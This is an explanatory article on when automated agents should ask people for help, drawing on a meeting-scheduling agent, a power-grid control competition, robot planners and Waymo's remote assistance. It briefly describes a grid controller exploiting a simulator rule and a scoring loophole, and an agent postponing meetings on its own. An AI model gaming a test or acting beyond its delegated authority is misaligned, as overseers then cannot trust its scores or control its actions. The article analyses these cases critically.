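A delay is most useful when the chance of an answer is moderate, because Friday doesn't need the extra time if the user is very likely to answer soon, and wastes it if the user is very unlikely to answer. Scerri and colleagues also proved that no number of delays is best in all cases. Any given number is optimal for some combination of the harm from waiting, the probability of a response and the quality of the decisions.

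Later agents have had difficulty with waiting too. Microsoft's *Tell me when* describes large language model agents that could check e-mail but failed when asked to watch for a colleague's reply, because they could not determine when to check.

### Seven months of use

To choose among strategies, the group used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results. A computer calculates the best action for every situation by comparing the possible results of each action. The model for one meeting had 2,800 situations, which differed in the time, the user's location, earlier delays and other details. In Chalupsky and colleagues' example of the resulting policy, the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, so Friday asks what to do. It keeps waiting at the start of the meeting, and five minutes later it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes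 on its own authority.

Scerri and colleagues calculated the expected utility of simple strategies in six cases. In each, the user stayed in one place.

| Meeting and user's role | User's location | Act at once | Ask, then act | Ask, delay, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, active | Office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, active | Away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Small, active | Meeting place | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 |
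| Large, passive | Office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, passive | Away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |
| Large, passive | Meeting place | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 |

Asking and then waiting indefinitely for an answer scored −277 in the best case and about −2 × 10¹⁷ in the worst. The worst-case score comes from the assumption that the harm from waiting grows exponentially. It shows only that the model strongly penalises an indefinite wait, since no meeting could do that much harm relative to the other scores.

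Asking and then acting was the best of these strategies, or within 0.15 of the best, in all six cases. The simple strategy that had failed also asked and then acted, but it always took control back after five minutes, while these calculations let the agent do so at the best moment for each case. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from a better time limit. A delay was worth more in the worked example because Friday's own decision was so poor. Friday's actual policies in these cases were more complicated, and in four of the six it postponed the meeting twice before asking anyone.

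More complicated strategies did better in a wider test, in which Scerri and colleagues generated random combinations of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers with different response times and abilities. In 70 per cent of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. Long strategies were most useful when the harm from waiting grew at a moderate rate. When it grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually to give the decision to the best decision-maker and wait.

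The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings between June and December 2000. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the Friday agent usually made at least half of those changes by itself. The group also chose speakers for its research meetings by auction, with each agent bidding on its user's behalf. Agents picked the speaker in five of seven auctions, and people stepped in for the other two because of unusual circumstances like a first-time visitor. Conditions varied so little between auctions that the group could replace the decision model with three lines of code for asking and then acting. When tested on the records of three auctions, that code closed the bidding within a few hours of when the full model had.

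None of the four earlier mistakes happened again. The remaining errors were mostly minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but the users were the researchers and their colleagues, and the new version did not run alongside the old one for comparison. The published results also do not show how many of Friday's own delays the users would have rejected, so a correction probability cannot be calculated from them.

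Some users changed their behaviour to suit the agents, coming to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Others were uncomfortable that their agents kept posting their location on a web page. *Electric Elves*, a retrospective on the project (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), lists privacy, social norms in the office and the question of when agents should act alone among its main lessons.

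### When higher costs lead to fewer questions

Scerri and colleagues tested whether an agent should consult its user more as mistakes become more serious. They varied the penalty for postponing a meeting and counted the situations in which the best policy was to ask. As the penalty increased, this number rose at first, then fell.

When postponing a meeting unnecessarily would do little harm, Friday does not need to ask the user. When a delay would do great harm, Friday clearly should not postpone, and it more often tells the others that the user is not coming. The user's answer is most valuable between these extremes, where it is hard to tell whether a delay is worth the harm.

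The number of situations in which Friday asks its user also rose and then fell as the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting increased, but for a different reason. When the penalty is high, Friday acts alone even if its decision is likely to be poor, because it cannot risk a slow reply. The TCAS computer must give orders without consulting anyone for much the same reason. The experiment counted situations in the policy, including some that hardly ever arise, so it does not show how often Friday would ask users in practice.

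### Constraints set by users

Users did not want to leave all these trade-offs to the designers' estimates. In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) argue that people who deal with agents want guarantees of safety beyond the agents' own calculations. They introduced four types of constraint, which let a user forbid an action in a given situation, forbid the situation altogether, require an action or require a situation.

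Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to noon, to protect their lunch break. Others required Friday to ask in certain situations. For example, a user who always answers when in the office could forbid Friday to do anything but ask if they are there when a meeting is due to start. Another constraint required Friday to ask five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the other participants about its user's attendance.

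A constraint holds however large the benefit of breaking it, whereas a penalty in an expected-utility calculation can be outweighed. If a user forbids an action in a situation, the probability that the agent ever takes it there must be zero. The computer works backwards from each prohibition. If the constraints rule out every action in some situation, it also rules out earlier actions that could lead there. It then chooses the remaining strategy with the highest expected utility. If a prohibition conflicts with a requirement, the prohibition takes priority, and the agent can alert the user to the conflict.

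Scerri and colleagues combined all their users' constraints, ten in total. These removed 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in the model and reduced the number of possible strategies to about its square root. Many strategies still remained, and no single user was able or willing to supply ten constraints, so users' constraints could limit the calculation but not replace it.

The group proved that its method obeys the constraints, but the proof assumes that the agent identifies its situation correctly. A rule that applies when the user is in the office has no effect if Friday's sensors wrongly place the user somewhere else. The constraints also can't ensure that the user answers a question Friday is required to ask. If a user forbids everything except asking until the matter is settled, and then never answers, Friday will wait indefinitely, as it did in the first version.

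### Estimating the chance of an answer

One objection to the method is that nobody knows in advance how quickly a particular person will answer on a given day. Scerri and colleagues used averages: five minutes for a question on the user's workstation, an hour for one on a handheld computer, and two days for a request to give a presentation. But an average of an hour could describe someone who always takes about an hour, or someone who usually answers in five minutes but sometimes not until the next day. The best time limit would be very different for these two people.

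The estimate does not always have to be accurate. In the worked example, asking and then acting is better than acting at once if the chance of an answer within five minutes is above about 0.09, so a designer who cannot tell whether the chance is 0.5 or 0.8 should still have the agent ask. Accuracy matters most near such a threshold. When Scerri and colleagues varied the average response time, the number of situations in which Friday should ask changed sharply around certain values and very little elsewhere. They also varied three costs and benefits separately, and the deployed system's settings for these were in ranges where small errors made little difference.

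The model that Chalupsky and colleagues describe could learn some probabilities from experience, such as the chance that a user would arrive on time. But an agent that seldom asks collects few response times, and an early run of slow answers could make it stop asking before it has learned much.

The deployed model also treated any answer from the user as correct. This is reasonable when the question is whether the user will come to a meeting, but it would have been wrong for the Patriot crew who confirmed the computer's mistake. If answers are often wrong, waiting for them prevents fewer errors. The model also handled each decision in isolation, but a user with several unanswered questions is less likely to reply promptly to any of them. This problem grows when one person has to supervise many machines.

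## Power grids: alarms drawn from a limited budget of attention

Power grid operators get many messages in a shift, so a designer has to decide which ones deserve attention. In 2021, the French grid company RTE and its research partners ran a competition in which every alarm sent to the human operator used up part of a limited attention budget.

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the competition's design and results. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), RTE started the series in 2019 to encourage research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions earn a reward. About 100 people took part in the 2021 round. Each entry was a controller that had to run a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks, in five-minute steps.

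Physical laws determine how electricity spreads over the available lines, so when one line drops out, the others carry more and may overload. In the simulation, a line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically, which could start a cascade. The run ended if any customers lost their supply. A program called the opponent disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours, at times the entrants could not predict. The controller could relieve an overload cheaply by switching lines and regrouping the connections inside substations, or expensively by changing the output of power plants. It had more than 70,000 switching actions to choose from.

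It took these actions without consulting anyone. In 2021, for the first time, the controller could send an alarm to an imaginary operator when it had little confidence in its own actions, naming which of three regions was at risk. Since no real operator could respond, the controller carried on after an alarm until the week ended or the grid failed. Alarms counted for 30 per cent of the final score and operating costs for 70 per cent.

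### The budget and the window

Each alarm uses 1 unit of attention. The budget recovers by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of 3, and the controller cannot send an alarm if it has less than 1 unit left. A full budget therefore allows three alarms in quick succession, but over a longer period the controller can average only one every 16 hours.

Marot and colleagues took 35 minutes before a failure as the ideal time for an alarm, because the operator then has time to study the problem. They accepted alarms up to 25 minutes earlier or later. An alarm in the last 10 minutes leaves too little time for that study, and one sent more than an hour ahead is not selective enough to count.

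Suppose the budget is full at 08:00, when a line overloads. The controller sends an alarm and deals with the overload. It sends another alarm for each of two more overloads, at 09:00 and 10:00. The grid fails at 18:00.

| Time | Event | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | First alarm | 2.00 |
| 09:00 | Second alarm | 1.06 |
| 10:00 | Third alarm | 0.13 |
| 17:00 | Window opens for the failure at 18:00 | 0.56 |
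| 17:50 | Window closes | 0.61 |
| 18:00 | Grid fails without a valid alarm | 0.63 |

The budget would not have reached 1 unit again until midnight, so the controller could not have warned the operators, however clear the danger was by 17:25. The failure scores −200. If the controller had not sent the third alarm, it would have had 1.59 units at 17:25, enough for an alarm worth 100 points.

The effect of sending an alarm depends on how much of the budget earlier alarms have left. A controller with a full budget can send one without consequence unless it needs three more in the next 16 hours. If it has just over 1 unit left, sending an alarm means it cannot warn of a failure later in the day. A false alarm carries no penalty beyond the budget it uses.

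### Checking the score formula

A week without a failure earns the full 100 points for alarms, and a failure without a valid alarm earns −200. For a failure with a valid alarm, Marot and colleagues print the formula

score = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| ÷ 25) × F,

where m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure, and F is 1 if the alarm names the right region and 0.67 if it does not. The scores in their results table do not fit this formula. They do fit if the timing penalty is squared:

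score = 100 × (1 − ((35 − m) ÷ 25)²) × F,

with F equal to two-thirds for a wrong region. The table compares the two formulas with the scores of the nine valid alarms that the two best controllers sent.

| Minutes before failure | Linear: right / wrong region | Squared: right / wrong region | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 / 13.3 | 36 / 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 40 / 26.7 | 64 / 42.7 | 42.7, 42.7 |
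| 35 | 100 / 66.7 | 100 / 66.7 | 100, 66.7 |
| 40 | 80 / 53.3 | 96 / 64 | 64, 64 |
| 45 | 60 / 40 | 84 / 56 | 56, 56 |

The squared penalty deducts less for alarms near the ideal moment. An alarm ten minutes early loses 16 per cent of its value, compared with 40 per cent under the printed formula.

The fit also shows that only one of the nine alarms named the right region. A controller that picked one of the three regions at random would be right three times in nine on average, and at most once about 14 per cent of the time. The two best controllers therefore showed no skill at locating the failure. An operator who trusted the alarm would usually have started in the wrong part of the grid.

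If each completed week scores 100 points, the published scores average 55.4 for the winner and 41.1 for the runner-up, but the leaderboard lists 51.9 and 31.2. The organisers may have weighted the weeks unequally.

### What the best controllers managed

The winning entry, Xd_silly, and the runner-up, SupremaciaChina, each completed 16 of the 24 weeks and failed in the other eight. Xd_silly sent a valid alarm before five of its failures, and SupremaciaChina before four. Alarms accounted for about 6 points of the 10-point gap between their final scores.

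These rates, 63 and 50 per cent, estimate the chance that the controller contacts the operator when it is about to go wrong, which is the first factor in the correction probability. The winner's rate is based on only eight failures, so its true value could be anywhere from about 24 to 91 per cent. The competition did not measure whether an operator would then find the problem and solve it in time.

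In six of the seven failures without a valid alarm, the controller's best alarm was slightly late, coming 10 minutes before the end, often just after the opponent had disconnected an important high-voltage line. If 10 minutes had been enough for operators to act, Xd_silly would have given adequate warning of all eight failures and SupremaciaChina of seven. The result depends heavily on the organisers' assumption about how quickly people can work. Grid operators today mostly search for a remedy by hand and test it in a simulator, which takes time. A faster tool could make later alarms useful.

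In the seventh failure, SupremaciaChina sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the grid collapsed. It then had no budget for another, and made a long series of switching actions before the collapse. In the same week, Xd_silly got through that crisis with four actions. It failed four days later, but it still had enough budget to send a valid alarm first.

Xd_silly sent an alarm only if it found no sequence of switching actions that would relieve an overload. It used a neural network to predict how switching actions would change the load on each line, searched for sequences of up to four actions, and tested the best ones in simulation. SupremaciaChina checked for overloaded or disconnected lines and used a learned model to estimate how appropriate an alarm was at that moment. It reacted faster to overloads than Xd_silly and had less than 1 unit of attention left for 10 per cent of the time,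 compared with 1.5 per cent for Xd_silly.

Even Xd_silly sent far more alarms than there were failures. It averaged 0.63 alarms a day, or about 83 over the roughly 132 days it kept the grid running, and gave valid warning of five failures. SupremaciaChina sent about 106 alarms and gave valid warning of four. Some of the other alarms may have marked real danger that the controller then averted, but an operator who stopped other work for each one would usually have found that the controller managed without help.

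Luck also played a part. In two of the weeks, both controllers sent their last alarm at about the right moment and then had no budget left for another. Marot and colleagues think the controllers would probably have sent another if they could.

### Why capable controllers are harder to write alarms for

Marot and colleagues tested simple alarm rules on two other controllers, using 24 scenarios, each a month long. One controller did nothing. The other was a capable expert system that simulated many possible remedies before acting. Both failed before the end of every scenario, so each had 24 failures to warn about.

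The first rule sent an alarm if a line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second rule also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack, and sent an alarm if the predicted overload was large enough and there had been no recent alarm.

| Controller | Valid alarms, first rule | Valid alarms, second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Simulates remedies | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

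The better rule found seven more failures of the idle controller but only three more of the capable one. Three extra alarms in 24 could easily be chance, and the gain would not be statistically significant even if the second rule had kept every valid alarm from the first.

With the idle controller, an overload on a weakened grid almost always leads to failure because nobody acts on it, so a rule that detects the overload in effect predicts the failure. The capable controller removes many overloads, so the same rule uses up the budget on alarms about problems that are soon resolved. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) notes that every solution since the first competition has used a threshold for line load to decide when to act. An alarm based on overloads therefore tends to go out just as the controller starts to respond.

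The failures that remain are also harder to predict, because the easily predicted ones no longer happen. They are sudden line losses and long sequences of actions that end badly. To predict them, an alarm rule has to estimate what this particular controller will do next and whether that action will work.

Marot and colleagues suggested that a program might learn to send better alarms. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) collected about 40,000 failures by three controllers and trained models to predict whether the grid would survive or fail within 5, 15 or 25 minutes. The models distinguished survival from imminent failure with 87 per cent accuracy. That is a good result on a balanced set of examples, but a grid that is running well has 288 five-minute steps a day. A model that was wrong about 13 per cent of them would give some 37 false warnings a day,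 against a budget of 1.5. Errors would tend to come in clusters, and a stricter threshold would reduce false warnings but miss more failures.

Predicting further ahead is harder still. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, trained classifiers to predict whether the grid would survive between about 3 and 17 hours after a disturbance. They wanted to use these predictions to rank possible actions. The classifiers ranked an action that led to survival above one that did not 57 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Telling a safe grid from a dangerous one may be easier than choosing between actions on the same grid, so this result does not rule out useful alarms several hours ahead.

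### How the budget compares with industrial guidance

No human took part in the 2021 competition, and alarms had no effect on the grid. The competition represented the operator's attention as a number that recovered at the same rate regardless of the time of day or what else was happening in the control room. A false alarm used as much of this attention budget as a valid one, although real operators would come to trust the controller less after many false alarms. The budget also left out fatigue, the tendency to check each new prompt less carefully.

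Industrial plants have set limits on alarms for much longer, based on experience with real operators. The best-known guide is Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), first published in 1999, whose fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation published a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009.

The equipment maker ABB says EEMUA's guide sets a target of less than one alarm every 10 minutes in steady operation, and fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes after a major upset. ABB's competitor Emerson reports that both documents give 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term, and that such targets come largely from the practical experience of companies on the committees. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, describes an alarm flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes, ending when the rate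 drops below five in 10 minutes.

One alarm every 10 minutes is 144 a day, or 96 times the competition's 1.5, but the two limits apply to different work. An industrial alarm may need only a glance and an adjustment, while an operator who receives the competition's alarm has to study a grid that may be about to fail. If each study took 35 minutes, 1.5 alarms would take less than an hour a day, while 144 would take 84 hours. The grid controller's alarms would also add to the control room's ordinary ones, so a small separate allowance makes sense, although the exact figure of 1.5 is not based on comparable experience.

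Real plants often exceed the guidance. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives power industry averages of 2,000 alarms a day and 350 in the busiest 10 minutes, where EEMUA recommends 144 and 10. A budget that blocks further alarms would prevent such floods, but it can also block the one that matters, as in the example of the failure at 18:00. Control rooms should not copy this block, and it would be safer to use the budget to train and test the controller, then let an urgent alarm through at any time. A gentler way to protect attention, included in ABB's summary of the EEMUA guide, is to reserve the highest priority for about 5 per cent of alarms.

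### Later competitions and tests with operators

*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) describes the next competition, which focused on grids with more renewable energy. The series ran every year until 2023. A successor followed in 2026 as part of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. According to Krame Kadurha and colleagues, the 2026 competition's scoring formula rewards low operating costs and the use of renewable energy, and has no term for alarms.

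Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test, usually deciding in less than a second. In the simulation, the opponent cancels an attack if any line on its list for that region is already out of service, so the controller kept one such line disconnected in each region to prevent attacks. In 764 local test runs, this helped to cut attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed weeks from 679 to 706, but a real storm would not follow that rule. The 2021 scoring could also be exploited, because a controller could get full marks on alarms by sending one and then letting the grid fail 35 minutes later. Marot and colleagues looked for signs of this in the weeks that the two best controllers failed and found none.

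The project's software still includes alarms. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) describes a platform that combines grid controllers, functions that predict when those controllers will fail, and an interface that shows operators risks and suggested actions. Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports the platform's release through LF Energy, an open-source foundation. The partners include RTE and TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures, along with protocols for testing operators' workload and trust. The project runs until March 2027.

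TenneT already has an AI tool, GridOptions, in its control room. It shows operators several ways to prevent overloads up to 24 hours ahead, with evidence for and against each. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with all eight of the senior operators who use it. Each did 11 small tasks, such as finding the overloaded lines and the switching actions that would relieve them. No operator failed a task, and four needed no help. Their trust in the tool averaged 69 out of 100. The three operators who rated their workload all gave it the lowest possible score.

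This test is better evidence about people than the competition provides, but it does not show whether operators would catch an error, because it included no case in which the tool's advice was poor. The protocol also differs from the competition's, because the operator decides when to open the tool and makes every decision. An operator who looks at tomorrow's forecast at a quiet moment has hours to compare plans, while the competition's operator would have had at most one hour.

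In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked TenneT operators to think aloud as they worked. The operators' decisions depended on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. Operators have plenty of time a day ahead, when the forecast may be wrong, but little in an emergency, when the problem is clear.

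Koster and colleagues therefore proposed a different form of contact for each period. After a sudden line loss, the system would notify the operator at once, and the operator would tell it to spend less than five minutes searching for a remedy in one region. If this worked in practice, some alarms that the 2021 rules rejected as too late could be useful. For problems expected later the same day, the operator would first adopt a plan. The system would keep checking the plan against new forecasts and alert the operator if conditions exceeded its limits. The operator would already know which problem the alert was about. Koster and colleagues have designed these exchanges but have not yet tested them with operators.

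## Robots and robotaxis that send people multiple-choice questions

A robot that cannot tell which of two bowls its owner means can send a short list of actions and let the person pick one. This is less work for the person than responding to an alarm about a power line, where the operator must work out what is wrong and what to do. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses similar questions on public roads. Short questions are quick to answer, but the answers can be wrong, and hundreds of cars may need answers at the same moment.

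### Asking when more than one action passes

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed a rule called KnowNo for deciding when a robot should send a person a list of options. Suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A large language model, a program trained to predict text, writes several possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". Each option is labelled with a letter, and its score is the probability the model gives to that letter as the answer. Scoring whole sentences would work less well, because a longer description gets a lower probability just for being longer.

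The robot compares each score with a cut-off. If exactly one option passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks. Suppose the scores are 0.48 for heating the plastic bowl, 0.40 for heating the metal bowl, 0.08 for putting the plastic bowl in the sink and 0.04 for an unlisted option, and the cut-off is 0.30. Two options pass, so the robot asks which bowl to heat. If the scores for the two bowls had been 0.80 and 0.12, it would have heated the plastic one without asking.

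The cut-off comes from past cases in which people have marked the right answer. For each case, the software records the model's score for that answer. With 400 cases and a permitted failure rate of 15 per cent, the cut-off is the 60th-lowest of these scores. If a new case resembles the old ones, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. It reaches the cut-off in 341 of them, a probability of just over 85 per cent. Statisticians call this method conformal prediction.

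If the person always picks the right answer when it passes the cut-off, the robot chooses correctly in at least 85 per cent of cases. This holds even if the model's scores are not accurate probabilities. A worse model produces a lower cut-off or scores that are closer together, so the robot asks more often.

An unlucky sample of 400 cases could still set the cut-off too high. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated to a stricter failure rate than their target, about 11 per cent for a target of 15 per cent, so that the guarantee would hold for 99 per cent of samples. For tasks with several steps, they used the lowest score that a right answer received at any step, which extends the guarantee to the whole task.

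They tested the rule on two real robots, one sorting toy food on a tabletop and the other handling objects in an office kitchen. The table compares the rule with always taking the highest-scoring option.

| Task | Target | Right plans without help | Right plans with help | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food to a person's taste | 75% | 41% | 76% | 92% |
| Handling objects in a kitchen | 85% | 62% | 87% | 67% |

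In the kitchen, help reduced wrong plans from 38 to 13 per 100, which gives a rough correction probability of two-thirds. The robot asked 67 questions to correct those 25 plans, and the other 42 did not change the outcome. A simpler rule, which added options until their scores reached a set total, matched the success rate but asked in 81 per cent of tasks. When the researchers substituted GPT-3.5, which tended to favour certain letters regardless of the options, the plans still met the target, but the robot would have asked in 86 per cent of cases.

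### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee holds only on average, over cases like those used for calibration. A robot calibrated in a kitchen has no guarantee in a workshop. Even in the kitchen, it could fail every time in some rare situation and still meet the 85 per cent target. The robot also gives no warning when the model is confidently wrong, because it acts without asking if only one option passes the cut-off.

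The experiments also assumed that people answer correctly. In the kitchen experiment, if people had answered one question in ten wrongly, the share of correct plans would have fallen from 87 to about 81 per cent, below the target. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises this assumption and proposes questions that are easier for people to answer.

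A stricter guarantee requires more questions. In the bowl example, if the designer lowers the cut-off from 0.30 to 0.06 to reduce failures, three of the four options pass instead of two. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) penalises the language model during training when a wrong option passes the cut-off alongside the right one. The robot then needed help less often than after ordinary training, while the guarantee stayed the same.

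Answering a robot's question does not always solve its problem. The owner can say which hole a block should go into, but that does not help if the robot cannot fit the block into either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes later methods that separate ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a system that makes this distinction. It generates ten possible movements, predicts how each would end, and uses a model that handles images and text to judge which outcomes fit the instruction. If one outcome passes the cut-off, the robot acts. If several pass, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to guide the arm by remote control.

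On ambiguous instructions, the system succeeded 15 percentage points more often than a version that picked a movement without calibration. In a task with a cup, people intervened in 6 per cent of steps, compared with 10 per cent when they watched the robot and stepped in as they saw fit. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as one step of intervention, so the comparison depends partly on how much effort it takes to answer a question.

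A single cut-off works less well for robots whose models turn camera images directly into movements, because their errors can build up gradually, as when a gripper drifts off course. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small program to recognise patterns in such a model's uncertainty. The program triggered help requests at 47 per cent of steps in failed runs, compared with 12 per cent for a calibrated cut-off. In successful runs, where help was unnecessary, the figures were 5 and 3 per cent. The improvement depended on an expert labelling every step of the training runs. When the program was trained only on whether each run had succeeded, it triggered requests at about 11 per cent of steps in failed runs, no better than the cut-off.

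### What a Waymo car asks

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to companies that run driverless vehicles to ask how their remote staff work. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can only give information or advice, and that if nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*).

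In its reply to Markey, Waymo says that a car contacts a remote agent when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context may help, even if it could confidently proceed. This trigger is broader than KnowNo's, where a robot with one clear option does not ask. Waymo keeps the frequency of requests secret, so outsiders cannot tell how broad the trigger is in practice.

Waymo's *Fleet response* describes how a car consults a human agent. If traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern, for example, the car may send the agent a question about which lane they are meant to close. The agent can watch live video, rewind it, and view a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. Many questions have only a few possible answers, such as yes or no, or one lane or another. In the most complex situations, the agent can also propose a path for the car to follow.

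The car keeps using its own sensors while it waits, and usually resolves the question before anyone answers. When an agent does answer, the reply takes seconds on average. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds each way from the American centres and 250 from those in the Philippines, so distance accounts for little of the delay. The car may reject the answer. In one case Waymo cites, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

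Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. With more than 400,000 rides a week, that would be about 34 rides an hour per agent if the rides were spread evenly. The 70 included a specialist team that deals with collisions and the police, so fewer were available for ordinary questions.

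These ratios are possible because each agent answers one request and then returns to a pool, rather than watching the cars. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators dealing with road works, found that one person can handle several requests at once, within limits that depend largely on how long a car can go without attention and how many missed requests are acceptable. The participants were alert and rested, which agents late in a shift may not be.

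### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers on already jammed streets.

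Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, and people filmed some of them stopped at blocked intersections with their hazard lights flashing. Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that cars were blocking emergency vehicles and called Waymo's chief executive to have the robotaxis taken off the road. The company suspended service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon, after tow trucks had worked for hours, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

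Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested that the cars might instead have rejected everything the agents recommended, or that the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith also pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive can then waste time, because a car may get permission to go while the one in front is still waiting. Waymo's later account supports the idea that the queue was overloaded, but does not show how well the company managed it.

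### Why 70 people can be plenty and then far too few

A staff that copes easily on an ordinary day can fail in a blackout. As an invented example, suppose that each of 3,000 cars needs an answer once every two hours, at times unrelated to the other cars, and that each answer takes an agent 30 seconds. The agents receive 25 requests a minute, which keeps 12.5 of them busy on average. Because the requests arrive independently, they seldom pile up, and the chance that more than 30 agents are needed at any moment is below one in 100,000. A staff of 70 should therefore be ample on an ordinary day.

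Suppose the traffic lights fail and 600 cars send requests within the same minute. The 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute, so the last car waits more than four minutes, even if the agents ignore the rest of the fleet. Answering every car within 30 seconds would take 600 agents. If the resulting traffic jam makes each scene harder to judge, so that each answer takes two minutes, the last car waits about 17 minutes.

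At the ordinary rate, these cars send about 13 million requests a year, so a surge of 600 adds less than 0.005 per cent. A planner who looks only at averages would miss the danger, which is that the requests in a surge have the same cause. Pooling agents across cities works when cars send requests independently of one another, but during a blackout they don't.

Under the same assumptions, the total number of requests on 20 December was probably not the main problem. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer, 70 agents could have handled them in 50 minutes. A backlog could still form if requests came in bursts, answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or few agents were certified for that type of question.

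Waymo responded by changing when its cars send confirmation requests. It said that it had introduced the requests as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. Software updates would give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively, and this shared information could replace hundreds of separate confirmations. An attention budget like the one in the power grid competition would not solve the problem, because it limits one controller's requests but does not coordinate requests from hundreds of controllers.

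The company also promised to improve its emergency procedures, coordinate more closely with the city and update its training for first responders. If the cars ask fewer questions, queues are less likely, but a car that misjudges a dark junction is also less likely to consult anyone before driving through.

### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, but in the autumn of 2025 Waymo cars in Austin stopped or slowed and then drove on too soon. According to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, this could happen when the software determined that the car might be holding up the bus and should move out of its way. Waymo updated the software in November and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 cars.

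By late January 2026 Austin had recorded at least two dozen violations, including at least four after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while the district's buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo had refused. The company said that none of the incidents had led to a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

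*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident on 12 January that involved a remote agent. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

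The car had stopped and moved only after the agent answered, which strongly suggests that the answer contributed. But these findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent answered "No". The car might have driven on without any answer, as others had done in the autumn.

This mistake counts toward r in the earlier rule for asking, the chance that the operator turns a correct action into a wrong one, because the car had already stopped as it should. The trigger worked, the agent replied in time and the car followed the reply, but asking probably made the outcome worse. KnowNo's guarantee would not cover such a case.

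The question's wording may have contributed to the mistake, because it combined two facts, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could mean that either was false. The question also treated both answers alike, although a mistaken "no" sent the car past children boarding a bus and a mistaken "yes" would only have delayed an empty car briefly. The protocol could require a second agent to confirm any answer that sends a car past a possible school bus. This would catch fewer mistakes than two fully independent checks, because both agents would be watching the same video.

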